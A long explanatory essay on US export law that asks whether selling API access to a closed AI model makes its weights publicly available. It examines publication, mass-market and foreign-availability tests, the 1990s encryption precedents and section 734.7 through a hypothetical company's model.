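# Does wide API access to an AI model make its weights publicly available?

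## The item, the capability and three kinds of availability test

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical information may go abroad, and to whom. US export law drops or loosens some of these controls when the thing they cover is already available, on the reasoning that restricting it would then achieve little. This is easy to apply to a book or a machine tool. It is harder to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, because a company can let millions of people use the model over the internet while nobody outside the company has a copy. Whether such a model counts as available depends on whether "available" refers to the model itself or to what people can do with it, and on which rule an official is applying.

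### One request, two models

Suppose a small engineering firm wants an AI model to find a fault in its software.

The firm could subscribe. An engineer pastes the code into a web page, or has one of the firm's programs send it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The provider runs the code through the model on its own servers and sends back an answer. The provider can inspect the request, filter the answer and keep a log. The engineer then has the answer and an account that works for as long as the provider allows.

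The firm could instead download a model. An engineer copies large files from a public website, loads them onto machines the firm owns or rents, and runs the same request. The model's developer never sees the request, and the firm keeps the model as well as the answer. If the developer later removes the files from the website, the firm's copy still works, and the firm can pass copies to others. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts that as a real barrier for casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made.

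The two answers may be word for word the same.

### Weights, and who holds them

The firm downloaded mainly the model's weights. A developer first writes an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and then trains the model by feeding it data and adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve. Those numbers are the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department office that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. It adds that outsiders can often find the architecture in public documents or work it out, but would need thousands of advanced chips running for months to produce weights for a leading model. So whoever has the weights, the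 surrounding code and enough computing power has, for practical purposes, the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, though researchers' definitions differ slightly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) requires only that the weights be widely available, and allows some restrictions on users, such as a minimum age of 18. A model can therefore be called open-weight in ordinary speech even if its use comes with conditions.

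Every other model is closed, and that word covers a good deal of ground. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places several very different arrangements under it:

- models that no outsider can use at all, such as Google's Flamingo;
- models that people reach only through a particular application, such as Midjourney v7;
- models that customers can build into their own products through an API, such as Anthropic's Claude 4;
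- models that customers can also fine-tune through the provider, meaning train a little further for their own purposes, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

"Closed" describes where a model's weights are kept, regardless of how many people use the model. Some closed models have far more users than most open-weight ones.

### What an export control does

The EAR apply to "items", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* defines as commodities, software and technology. Not every item needs a licence, which is the government's written permission for a transaction. The bureau tells exporters that this depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. For example, the same computer may need a licence for export to one country but not to another.

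In January 2025 BIS put model weights on the list of controlled items. The rule covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country, with exceptions for certain recipients and destinations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), reported that by mid-2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations but BIS was not enforcing it. The text is still useful because its drafters had to decide what would make a set of weights too available to be worth controlling.

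### Three tests for availability

An availability test is a rule under which officials lift, relax or question a control because people can already obtain what it restricts, or something comparable. Three kinds matter for AI models, and each depends on different facts.

Under the publication test, the official checks whether the item itself is already public. With a few exceptions, the EAR does not cover software or technology that its owner has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (*§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). In the 2025 rule, BIS applied this test directly to AI and left all published weights uncontrolled, partly because it judged that, for the time being, the value of open-weight models to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks.

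The mass-market test comes from the rules on encryption, the scrambling of data so that only intended readers can use it. Some encryption products move into a more lightly controlled class because of "the way they are sold", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*. Officials consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill a buyer needs, the sales channels, the typical customer and whether the supplier turns anyone away. Passing this test brings a smaller benefit, because the product stays within the EAR and its maker may still have to classify it and report to BIS.

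The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguishes wide sale from publication. Its encryption guidance gives the example of a smartphone app that meets the mass-market criteria. The developer must first classify the app under the mass-market rules. If the developer then offers it as a free download, the app counts as publicly available and is no longer subject to the EAR. A developer can classify an app as mass-market without ever making it publicly available.

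The comparison test concerns what people can get from other sources. Its most formal version in US law is foreign availability. Under eCFR's *§ 768.1 Introduction*, the government examines whether buyers can in fact obtain an item of comparable quality from a non-US source, in a quantity large enough to make the US control ineffective. Even if the government finds that they can, the President can keep the control for reasons of national security, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

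The 2025 rule had its own comparison test, which exempted closed models less capable than the best published model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free to download. The published model could be American, whereas a finding of foreign availability needs a foreign source. BIS also did not control models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, partly because foreign sources already offered them.

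People who study AI risk reason similarly when they ask about "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release may add only a little risk while the total rises a lot. The 2025 exemption would have allowed this kind of gradual increase, because every stronger published model would have raised the level below which closed weights were exempt.

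### An invented model under each test

A hypothetical American company, Harrow, has a closed model called Larch. Thirty million people around the world pay 20 dollars a month to use it, and anyone with a payment card can subscribe. A foreign company sells API access to a model that is about as good. The best model anyone can download is clearly worse than both. The US government controls Larch's weights on the terms of the 2025 rule, and Harrow argues that the government should lift the controls because Larch is already available to everybody.

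Harrow has a poor case if it relies on publication, because the controlled item is the weights, and nobody outside Harrow can obtain them, let alone pass them on. The number of customers makes no difference.

Harrow does much better on the mass-market factors. The price is low and the same for everyone, no special skill is necessary, sales are enormous, and the company turns almost nobody away. But the existing test covers encryption hardware and software, and Harrow is selling the use of Larch. Congress or BIS would have to create a similar test for AI and decide that sales of a service count towards mass-market status for the weights behind it. Even if Harrow passed that test, it would still have some duties, though lighter ones.

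Under the comparison test, the relevant API is the foreign company's, not Larch's own. On the wording of the 2025 rule, that company's model would not help Harrow, because nobody has published its weights either. An official with more discretion might ask what refusing a licence for Larch's weights keeps from a foreign buyer. Refusal might keep very little from a buyer who only wants answers, but the foreign company's API is no substitute for a buyer who wants a copy to keep and alter.

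Small changes to the story can change one test's result without changing the others. In the table, "met" means that the facts would support relaxing the control. The mass-market column shows the results if that test were extended to AI services.

| What changes | Publication | Mass market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not met | Probably met | Disputed |
| Harrow admits only customers it has vetted | Not met | Not met | Disputed, as before |
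| The foreign rival shuts down | Not met | Probably met | Not met |
| A foreign laboratory posts equally capable weights for anyone to download | Not met | Probably met | Met |
| Harrow posts Larch's weights, free and without conditions | Met | No longer matters | No longer matters |

### Two readings of "available"

Behind Harrow's argument lies a disagreement about what has to be available.

On the item reading, the thing the government controls must itself be publicly available. The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and a capability such as finding software faults is none of these. People obtain an item when they come to hold it, and API customers never hold the weights, which stay on the provider's servers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). This matters because the provider loses control of weights that other people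 hold. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of use, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes the spread of open weights as quick and irreversible.

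BIS treated weights and API access differently in its 2025 rule. It feared that a terrorist group with a leading model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, but it placed no new restrictions on APIs. If API access made the weights available, BIS would have been protecting the weights while allowing developers to release them through APIs.

The capability reading starts from the purpose of the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule by what people might do with advanced models, such as designing chemical or biological weapons or mounting cyberattacks, and it compared closed models with published ones by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. If a government controls weights to keep a certain kind of help from a certain buyer, and the buyer can purchase that help through an API, the control achieves little, even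 if the buyer never obtains the weights. The foreign-availability rules lend this reading some support. Officials who judge "comparable quality" under the eCFR definition begin with an item's function and may weigh any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. Toh and Jain similarly complain that people debating AI releases argue about API or weights when they should be asking who may obtain a given capability.

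The capability reading can support either looser or tighter controls. Harrow would use it to free Larch's weights from control, since the help they provide is already on sale. An official who thinks that help should not be sold could use the same reading to restrict the API. Toh and Jain side with the official and would let only vetted organisations use the most capable systems, even through a hosted service. Anthropic says that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The item reading also gives each side something, because it keeps Larch's weights under control however many people subscribe but leaves the thirty million subscriptions outside that control.

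## How encryption rules sorted software by the way it reached the public

American officials faced a version of this disagreement over encryption programs in the 1990s. Anyone could buy a book with the code printed in it, and people abroad could find similar programs on the internet, yet the US government required licenses to export the programs under its arms rules. In 1996 the President decided that foreign availability would not exempt them from export controls. Four years later the government lifted those controls for most of them anyway, under rules that depended on how each program reached its users. These decisions are the closest precedent for Harrow's claim that thirty million subscribers make Larch publicly available.

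### Function ahead of availability

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption products through the US Munitions List. On 15 November 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which set the terms for moving these products to the Commerce Department and the EAR. Commerce made the transfer in an interim rule published on 30 December (Federal Register, 1996).

Under the EAR, exporters could ordinarily argue that foreign buyers had other sources. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, stopped applying the foreign-availability provisions to encryption products. He determined that exporting them could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that nobody could debate the facts about foreign supply in public or in court without exposing classified information. The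 Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign supply when deciding on a licence or lifting a control, but had no duty to act on it.

A programmer can read an encryption program to learn a method, and anyone can run it to hide messages. Clinton also wrote that the government had to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any "possible informational value", and he barred officials from treating it as "technology", the EAR's word for technical information.

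This reasoning also weakens the publication test, since a program does the same work after publication as before. Accordingly, the regulations kept encryption software under the EAR even when its owner had made it public, as a note in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) from the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, the earlier name of BIS) confirms. Most other software left the EAR when it was published.

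The reasoning in Clinton's order applies to weights at least as well as it does to encryption software. Few people would read billions of numbers for the ideas in them, and a published model works as well as a secret one. A government could therefore use the same reasoning to control even published weights. BIS chose to leave them uncontrolled in 2025, but the encryption precedent did not require it to.

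So Harrow could not cite the order for the view that availability ends a control automatically. The order might be more useful to an official who wanted to restrict Larch's API, because API customers receive the model's function but very little information about how it works. But Clinton addressed products, software and the assistance that Americans gave to foreigners, such as training, and did not mention running software for someone else.

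### The book and the disk

Eight months before the order, a court had already considered whether the government could treat the same code differently in different forms.

In February 1994 the programmer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its arms rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier. Part Five prints source code, the instructions as programmers write them, for several encryption methods. The department answered in March that the rules did not cover the book, so it could go to any country without an individual licence. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the source code from Part Five, and the department classed it as a defence article. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

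In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the disk's classification, so he considered only Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code on the disk. He then found that the government was controlling the disk because it could help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications, not because of the ideas the code expressed.

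Karn also argued that controlling the disk protected nothing, because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not second-guess. But he added that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. The presence of some copies abroad did not show that further exports were harmless. Government lawyers made a similar point when the case returned to the district court, arguing that unlimited export of a ready-made product was far more dangerous than some source code on the internet.

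Karn also complained that it made no sense to control the disk but not the book. Richey thought the difference was rational. Someone could scan the printed code or type it into a computer, but Karn had conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk. The distinction rested on how much work it took to turn the text into a working program. It was thin, because one typist abroad could do the work once and share the file with everyone else. The disk also took work, since a user still had to compile the code into a form that a computer can run.

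A test based on form is easy to apply because an official can tell a book from a disk without judging how dangerous the contents are. But form matters only as a proxy, in this case for ease of use. A large AI model is easier to use through an API, which requires a web browser and a payment card, than by downloading its weights, which requires expensive machines and some skill. If the government controlled the disk because it was more convenient than the book, then API access resembles the disk and the weights resemble the book.

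The comparison reverses if the concern is that people can copy the model and run it without oversight. Weights then resemble the disk, and API access resembles neither the book nor the disk. Richey did not need to choose between these concerns, because both the book and the disk gave the user a copy. *Karn* therefore supports treating the same content differently according to its form, but it does not settle which form of an AI model should be treated more strictly.

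Richey's ruling is also a modest precedent. He asked only whether the distinction was rational, which is a low standard, and an appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after Commerce had taken over encryption export controls. By then, another trial judge had reached a different result in a case that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought over his own source code. Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, held that the licensing requirements were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the outcome of such cases generally depended on whether the court saw the encryption item as essentially expressive or functional. A court that asked this about weights would probably find them more functional than source code, because programmers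 read source code.

### The retail route

In September 1999 the White House announced a more permissive policy, and BXA put it into effect on 14 January 2000. BXA did this mainly through licence exceptions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* defines as authorisations to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence.

After a technical review, an exporter could now send almost any encryption product, however strong, to companies and individuals abroad. Sales to foreign governments still required a licence unless BXA had classified the product as "retail". Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained closed to retail and non-retail products.

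A retail product had to be generally available to the public in at least one of these ways:

- shops independent of the manufacturer sold it in physical form;
- its maker had designed it specifically for individual consumers, whether they received it on a disk or over a network;
- its maker sold it in large volume and without restriction, by post, by telephone or electronically.

Buyers also had to be able to install and use the product without substantial support, and its encryption had to be difficult for them to change. The product did not qualify if the maker had tailored the encryption to a customer's order. High-end routers and other equipment for carrying large volumes of network traffic did not qualify at all.

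The exporter had to describe the product's encryption methods and key lengths to BXA and explain how the design kept users from altering them. Thirty days after submitting a complete request, the exporter could ship to non-government buyers unless BXA objected, but it could not sell to governments until BXA had classified the product. Few requirements applied after that. For example, exporters did not have to report retail sales to individual consumers or free and anonymous downloads.

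The support condition gives no clear answer for Larch because its drafters had in mind a product that runs on the buyer's own equipment. BXA used "substantial support" to mean a service contract or other significant help beyond the minimum the product needed to operate. A help desk did not count. With Larch, Harrow's servers do all the computing each time a customer asks a question. That could count as substantial support, or as simply what the product needs to operate.

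One clause in BXA's rules looks more like the capability reading, because under it what a program could do mattered more than how it was sold. Encryption products and "network-based applications" counted as retail if their functionality was equivalent to that of a retail product. A company that sold a program only to businesses, under negotiated contracts, could use this clause if the program did the same job as one sold in computer shops.

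Harrow might hope for an equivalent clause for AI, since Larch is certainly a network-based application in the everyday sense. But although BXA did not define the phrase, the products it listed alongside the clause included servers and client-server programs, which an exporter delivers to someone. The clause also required a comparison with a product that BXA had already classified as retail. Having subscribers would not meet that requirement, and the best downloadable model is clearly worse than Larch. The 2025 exemption for closed models weaker than the best published one worked on much the same principle.

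### The source-code route

BXA treated source code separately, partly to accommodate what it called the "open source" approach to software development. A developer who made encryption source code publicly available could export it without review, and only had to send BXA the code's internet address, or a copy, by the time of export. BXA set no conditions about support or sales volume for this code, and users could change it.

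The details depended on the developer's terms:

| Kind of source code | What the developer had to do | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public, with no royalty on products made from it | Notify BXA | Anyone outside the seven excluded countries |
| Public, with a royalty agreement for commercial products | Notify BXA | Anyone outside the seven excluded countries |
| Not public | Submit the code for review | Non-government users outside those countries |

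In practice, the rules treated software in the first two rows almost the same, though under different licence exceptions, so charging for commercial use did not make code less public. The rules treated code differently if it was kept from the public, however many customers used programs built from it.

People in the seven excluded countries could also reach a public website, and BXA accepted that developers could not police this. A developer was not allowed to knowingly send the code to those countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not by itself establish knowledge of a prohibited export. By contrast, a company that offered non-retail encryption programs for download had to check that the requesting computer did not have a foreign government's internet address, warn the recipient about export controls, and obtain a statement that the software was not for a government.

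All these provisions dealt with the transfer of code across the border. Under the regulations, a person exported encryption software by downloading it to a place outside the United States, or by making it available for transfer there without adequate precautions. A customer who sends Larch a question downloads an answer, not the code. Whether remote use still gives that customer something export law controls is a separate question.

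### Companies that used encryption to serve others

The January 2000 rule included a paragraph on services, which let internet and telecommunications companies abroad obtain any encryption product under the licence exception and use it to serve the general public. They could use retail products to provide any service to anyone, but using other products to provide a service specific to a government, such as running a private network for a ministry, required a licence.

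Suppose an American firm sold a powerful encryption system to a telephone company in Brazil, which used it to protect ten million customers' calls. BXA's rules covered the sale and placed some limits on which services the company could provide. The customers needed no authorisation of their own, and they never held the system.

This is the closest the encryption rules came to API access, and it offers Harrow little support. Although ten million people benefited from the system, the Bureau of Export Administration did not treat it as retail, because equipment built to carry traffic on that scale fell outside the retail class by definition. Unlike the number of people who bought copies of a product, the number who used a service that ran on it could not help it qualify as retail.

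The Brazilian case is not an exact comparison, because there a controlled product left the United States and reached a foreign company, whereas Larch's weights stay on Harrow's servers and only questions and answers cross the border. The paragraph on service providers did not cover that arrangement. BXA said it wanted buyers of encryption to be able to serve their own customers, and wrote the rule to allow this.

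The rule also uses the phrase "application programming interfaces", which could mislead a modern reader. BXA was defining an "open cryptographic interface", a feature that lets a customer insert encryption into a product without the manufacturer's help. It said a general programming interface was not "open" in this sense if it contained no encryption of its own. The passage is about altering a product, not selling access to a program on a distant server.

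### What remains of these rules

In October 2000, the government loosened the system further for the European Union and eight more countries, dropping the thirty-day wait and the distinction between government and other buyers (Federal Register, 2000).

The mass-market test has since replaced the "retail" label in the regulations. The test comes from the Cryptography Note, a passage in the control list that implements an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In January 2000 the note covered only products with keys of up to 64 bits, so a consumer program with longer keys could qualify as retail but not as mass-market. (A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls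 in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) extended mass-market treatment beyond 64 bits.

The EAR still contains Clinton's reasoning that encryption is dangerous for what it does, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given up most controls on encryption that anyone can copy. Section 742.15, BIS's *Encryption items*, repeats that the government controls encryption software for its functional capacity, but it now excludes publicly available source code from the EAR, even code with a royalty agreement. Developers no longer have to notify BIS of public code that uses standard encryption methods, a change that the law firm Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021) dates to March 2021. They must still notify BIS of public code that uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods.

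Section 740.17, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, sets out the main licence exception. As it stood in February 2025, source code that was not public still required a classification request, and so did encryption that users could easily change. Large network equipment also remained in a stricter class, with one threshold covering equipment that encrypts calls or other media for more than 2,500 endpoints, such as individual phones. Under that threshold, the capacity to serve many users is a reason for more control. The exception also does not authorise anyone to provide "any service" in the countries under the tightest US restrictions, which shows that the drafters could mention services explicitly when they meant to cover them.

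Two pieces of guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deal with programs that rely on code located elsewhere. *Identifying Encryption Items*, an archived page, explains that officials judge an item by the encryption it uses, even if the code that performs the encryption does not come with it, as when a mail program relies on its operating system to encrypt messages. *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* adds that a product does not become publicly available merely because it calls on public source code. Harrow has the reverse arrangement, a public service that relies on private weights, so the guidance counts against Harrow only by analogy.

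### Four ways of reaching a user

The table compares the two kinds of software that BXA had in mind in 2000 with the two main ways of offering an AI model. It describes typical cases and omits exceptions. For example, some modern programs stop working when they can't connect to their maker's servers, and some open-weight models come with terms that limit what users may lawfully do.

| What the public gets | Does the user keep a copy? | Can the user read it? | Can the user change it? | Can the user pass it on? | Can the supplier cut the user off? |
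|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail program | Yes | Usually not | Not the encryption, at least not easily | In practice yes, though the seller may forbid it | Only from updates and support |
| Public source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open weights | Yes | The numbers, but seldom what they mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| API access | No | No | Only by fine-tuning that the provider offers | Only the answers | Yes |

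BXA wrote its 2000 rule for the first two rows. It relaxed its controls on both retail programs, which were sealed products, and public source code, which users could inspect and change. In both cases, users held copies that the supplier could not take back, so BXA had to decide before the export how much control to give up. It based that decision on facts about the product and how it was sold.

The encryption rules of 2000 were not written with open weights in mind, but the third row differs from the second only in what a reader can learn. Weights are not source code, so the encryption route does not literally cover them, but the general rule on published software and technology can.

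API access differs from the other three rows in the first and last columns. The encryption rules did not need to address whether the user kept a copy or whether the supplier could end the use, because the answers were the same for all the software they freed. They dealt with services only where a provider first obtained a product. Harrow has never supplied its product to anyone. Its sales resemble those of a retail program, but nothing in the encryption rules makes software publicly available because its answers are sold.

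## What "published" requires, and whether an API can meet it

Besides the rules specific to encryption, Harrow can also try the general rule in section 734.7 of the EAR, which covers almost every kind of software and technology. Its first example of publishing is a subscription that anybody can buy, and Harrow sells one. If that makes Larch "published", the EAR do not apply to Larch, and Harrow needs neither a licence nor a lighter class of control.

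### The definition and its examples

In the eCFR text, current to August 2026, the definition has four elements:

- the thing is "technology" or "software";
- it is unclassified;
- it has become available to the public;
- nothing restricts its "further dissemination".

Commodities don't meet the first element, however many people buy them. Model weights do, whether they are considered software or technology. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as software programs but listed their weights under 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

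The current wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). BIS explained there that "unclassified" refers to the government's system of national security secrets, so a company's trade secret is unclassified. It also explained that neither copyright nor ordinary property rights in the physical medium counts as a restriction on further dissemination. A book is therefore published even though its readers may not print and sell copies.

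The regulation gives five examples of how something becomes available without restriction: open subscriptions; libraries and other collections open to the public; conferences and trade shows that interested people can generally attend; unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on a public website; and papers, datasets or algorithms submitted to editors, researchers or conference organisers with the intention of publishing them. The words "such as" introduce the list, so an owner can also publish in other ways.

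Owners do not need permission to publish. When the Bureau of Industry and Security consulted on the definition of "published", one commenter observed that a company could apparently free controlled technology from the Export Administration Regulations just by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the rule didn't say how long the material had to stay online. The Bureau kept the definition despite these objections.

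There are two exceptions. First, published encryption software stays under the EAR, except for object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) whose source code meets the conditions in § 742.15. In 2016 BIS also kept the distinction between printed and electronic source code that Philip Karn had objected to. Second, posting a file online does not remove it from the EAR if the file is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver.

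Both exceptions apply mainly to files that do something when a machine runs them, as weights do. BIS could have added an exception for weights but has not.

Elsewhere the usual phrase is "in the public domain". In copyright law this describes a work that nobody owns, but the EU's dual-use regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists use it for technology or software that has become available without restrictions on its further dissemination. They too disregard copyright. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its own wording as substantially the same as that of Wassenaar and three other export control groups. The main differences are that the American text adds "to the public" and gives examples. A European Harrow would have less text to rely on, because the EU definition does not mention subscriptions.

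### The argument from subscriptions

The best case for treating Larch as published has three steps:

1. A subscription open to anyone who wants it is a way of publishing software.
2. Access to Larch through the API is a subscription open to anyone who wants it.
3. Harrow has therefore published Larch.

The wording of the rule somewhat supports this argument. Before 2016, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* required a periodical or other publication to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution. A company that charged customers for profit would have struggled to meet that condition. The present text does not limit the price. It also allows distribution "in any form", and the public does not have to understand what it gets, since few people who buy a program could read its object code. Harrow could add that a subscriber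 who can use every function of Larch already has everything about it that matters.

The difficulty is that the subscription example requires the subscription to be open "to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase the published information", so a subscription publishes only what the subscriber obtains. A magazine subscription publishes the magazine but not the reporters' notebooks, even though every article draws on them.

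The history of the phrase supports this reading. An older version of the arms export rules, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), lists subscriptions with newsstands, bookstores, public libraries and second-class mail, a postal rate for periodicals. The current arms rules keep nearly the same list, as CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34* shows, and their subscription wording is almost identical to that of § 734.7. The drafters were thinking of printed periodicals. The example can also cover newer things, such as an online journal, but a reader of one still obtains the articles.

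### What a subscriber obtains

A Larch subscriber receives the model's answers but not its weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses borders as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". BIS has made the same distinction for ordinary software. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing about one of its advisory opinions, reports that letting customers use software only in the cloud does not count as exporting it to them.

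Harrow has a good reply, which is that publication does not always require handing over a copy. The questions and answers that BIS issued with its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, cover a scientific conference where people may take notes but not make recordings. A paper given there counts as published, even though nobody leaves with a copy. If the organisers ban notes, the conference is not open and the exception does not apply.

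But the speaker at that conference tells the audience what is in the paper. If she instead used a secret formula to answer their questions, they could write down every answer and repeat it to anyone. She would have published the answers, but the formula would still be secret. Similarly, Larch's customers can record every answer they receive without learning the weights that produced it.

Harrow also posts documentation on an open website, such as instructions for programmers and reports on how Larch performed in tests. Posting these documents publishes them, but it doesn't publish the weights, because officials can treat parts of one project differently. In its answers on research, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that if a scientist publishes most of her results and holds some back for security reasons, only the part she holds back becomes subject to the EAR.

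Even the model's answers are not automatically public. When an engineer asks Larch about a fault in her code, only she gets the reply, and it reaches the public only if somebody posts it. This could matter a good deal for some answers. Just Security warns that a user in a restricted country might get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. If such an answer contained controlled technical information that was not already public, Harrow could not defend it by arguing that anyone else could have subscribed and asked.

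### Terms of service

Suppose Harrow's terms resemble those of many AI companies. Customers may share Larch's answers with anyone, but they may not use those answers to train a competing model, share their accounts, or try to extract the weights. Harrow does not open accounts in certain countries, and it closes the accounts of people who break its rules.

If a provider refuses customers from some countries, it is doubtful that "any individual" can subscribe. The Bureau of Industry and Security does tolerate some barriers. It says a library is still open to the public if it controls entry to prevent theft or keep its users safe. A conference is still open if the organisers admit the first people to apply, or choose applicants by their competence, experience or responsibility. By analogy, an API might still count as open if the provider asks for a payment card or closes an abuser's account,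 but turning people away because of where they live is harder to fit into either example.

The terms on sharing cause Harrow less trouble but also help it less. The ban on training competitors limits how customers use the answers, but they can still share them freely. These terms don't affect the weights, because "further dissemination" applies only to something customers have already received, and they never receive the weights.

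Even if a court is generous about the first two steps, the argument fails at the last one. An open subscription can publish only what subscribers receive, and API subscribers don't receive the weights.

### The essay that called § 734.7 a "plausible out"

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, takes a more favourable view. It discusses the Commerce Department's order that Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The essay calls § 734.7 "a plausible out" for the company because the section excepts software that has been "widely disseminated".

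Under the definition, whether something is published does not depend on how widely it has spread. A doctoral thesis that is readily available in a single university library counts as published, even if nobody has ever borrowed it. A program with ten million users would not count if each of them had agreed to keep it confidential.

The Harvard Law Review essay does not develop the point, which is hard to reconcile with its main argument. The essay questions whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. If no user has received the model, it is hard to see how the public has received it.

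Anthropic could still use § 734.7 as a fallback. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order treats API access as a "release", the EAR's term for revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If a court accepted that, Anthropic could argue that it had published the model before the order arrived, because the same access must have revealed it to all its other subscribers. The government would then have to explain why access reveals a model to one foreign person but not to the public.

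To win on this ground, Anthropic would have to establish that:

- customers received the controlled model, and not just answers from it;
- any individual could subscribe, which it would have to show for each model separately;
- customers were free to pass on what they had received.

If the government won on the meaning of "release", Anthropic would meet the first of these requirements, but the last would remain a serious obstacle. A company can reveal a secret to a million people without publishing it if they aren't free to tell anyone else. A customer who forwards one of Fable's answers does not pass on the model itself.

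The essay also compares § 734.7 with an exception for "informational materials" in US sanctions law, and connects both with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The company Legion Legaltech made an argument based on informational materials in its 23 June lawsuit against the order. But as Harvard Law Review notes, that exception limits the President's powers under the sanctions statute, and the EAR have no such limit. Free-speech concerns might persuade a judge to read § 734.7 broadly. The judge would still need to identify something that Anthropic had made available to the public, and the weights are a poor candidate.

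### Five harder cases

Suppose Harrow drops its fee and sign-up page, so that anyone who opens its website can immediately ask Larch questions. The service would then undoubtedly be open to the public, but under the definition, Harrow clearly would still not have published the weights.

The answer changes if the website sends the weights to the visitor's browser, as is possible with some small models. The visitor sees the same text box, but Harrow has now put the weights on a public site. It has therefore published them, unless its terms forbid people to pass them on.

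Next, suppose that anyone can download the weights, under a licence that bars some uses, such as building weapons. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, claims that every open-weight model automatically counts as published, and gives Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as examples. That is probably right for a licence that limits only use, because the definition concerns restrictions on dissemination, and a person who may not build a weapon with the weights may still share them.

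"Automatically" is too strong, though, because some licences also limit who may receive copies or on what terms. BIS disregards copyright, so a licensor could argue that these conditions don't count because they are only an exercise of copyright. An official could reply that a promise not to pass the files on is exactly what "restrictions upon its further dissemination" means. Neither the regulation nor BIS's explanation of it defines the line between exercising copyright and imposing a forbidden restriction.

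Because of this uncertainty, a model that anyone could download but nobody could redistribute might have been legally closed under the 2025 control, although most people would call it open. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a closed-weight model as one "with weights that are not published".

Harrow could instead offer the weights only to researchers it has approved. If they must promise not to share the files, as is usual in such arrangements, the weights are not published. If they may share the files freely, the question is harder to decide. The conference answer shows that an owner can select people by scientific competence and still make something available to "the public", provided that all qualified people are eligible. The pre-2016 text in the Code of Federal Regulations went further and included distribution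 to "a community of persons interested in the subject matter", such as the scientists in a discipline. The current text omits those words, but BIS said in 2016 that it was keeping the scope of the definition the same.

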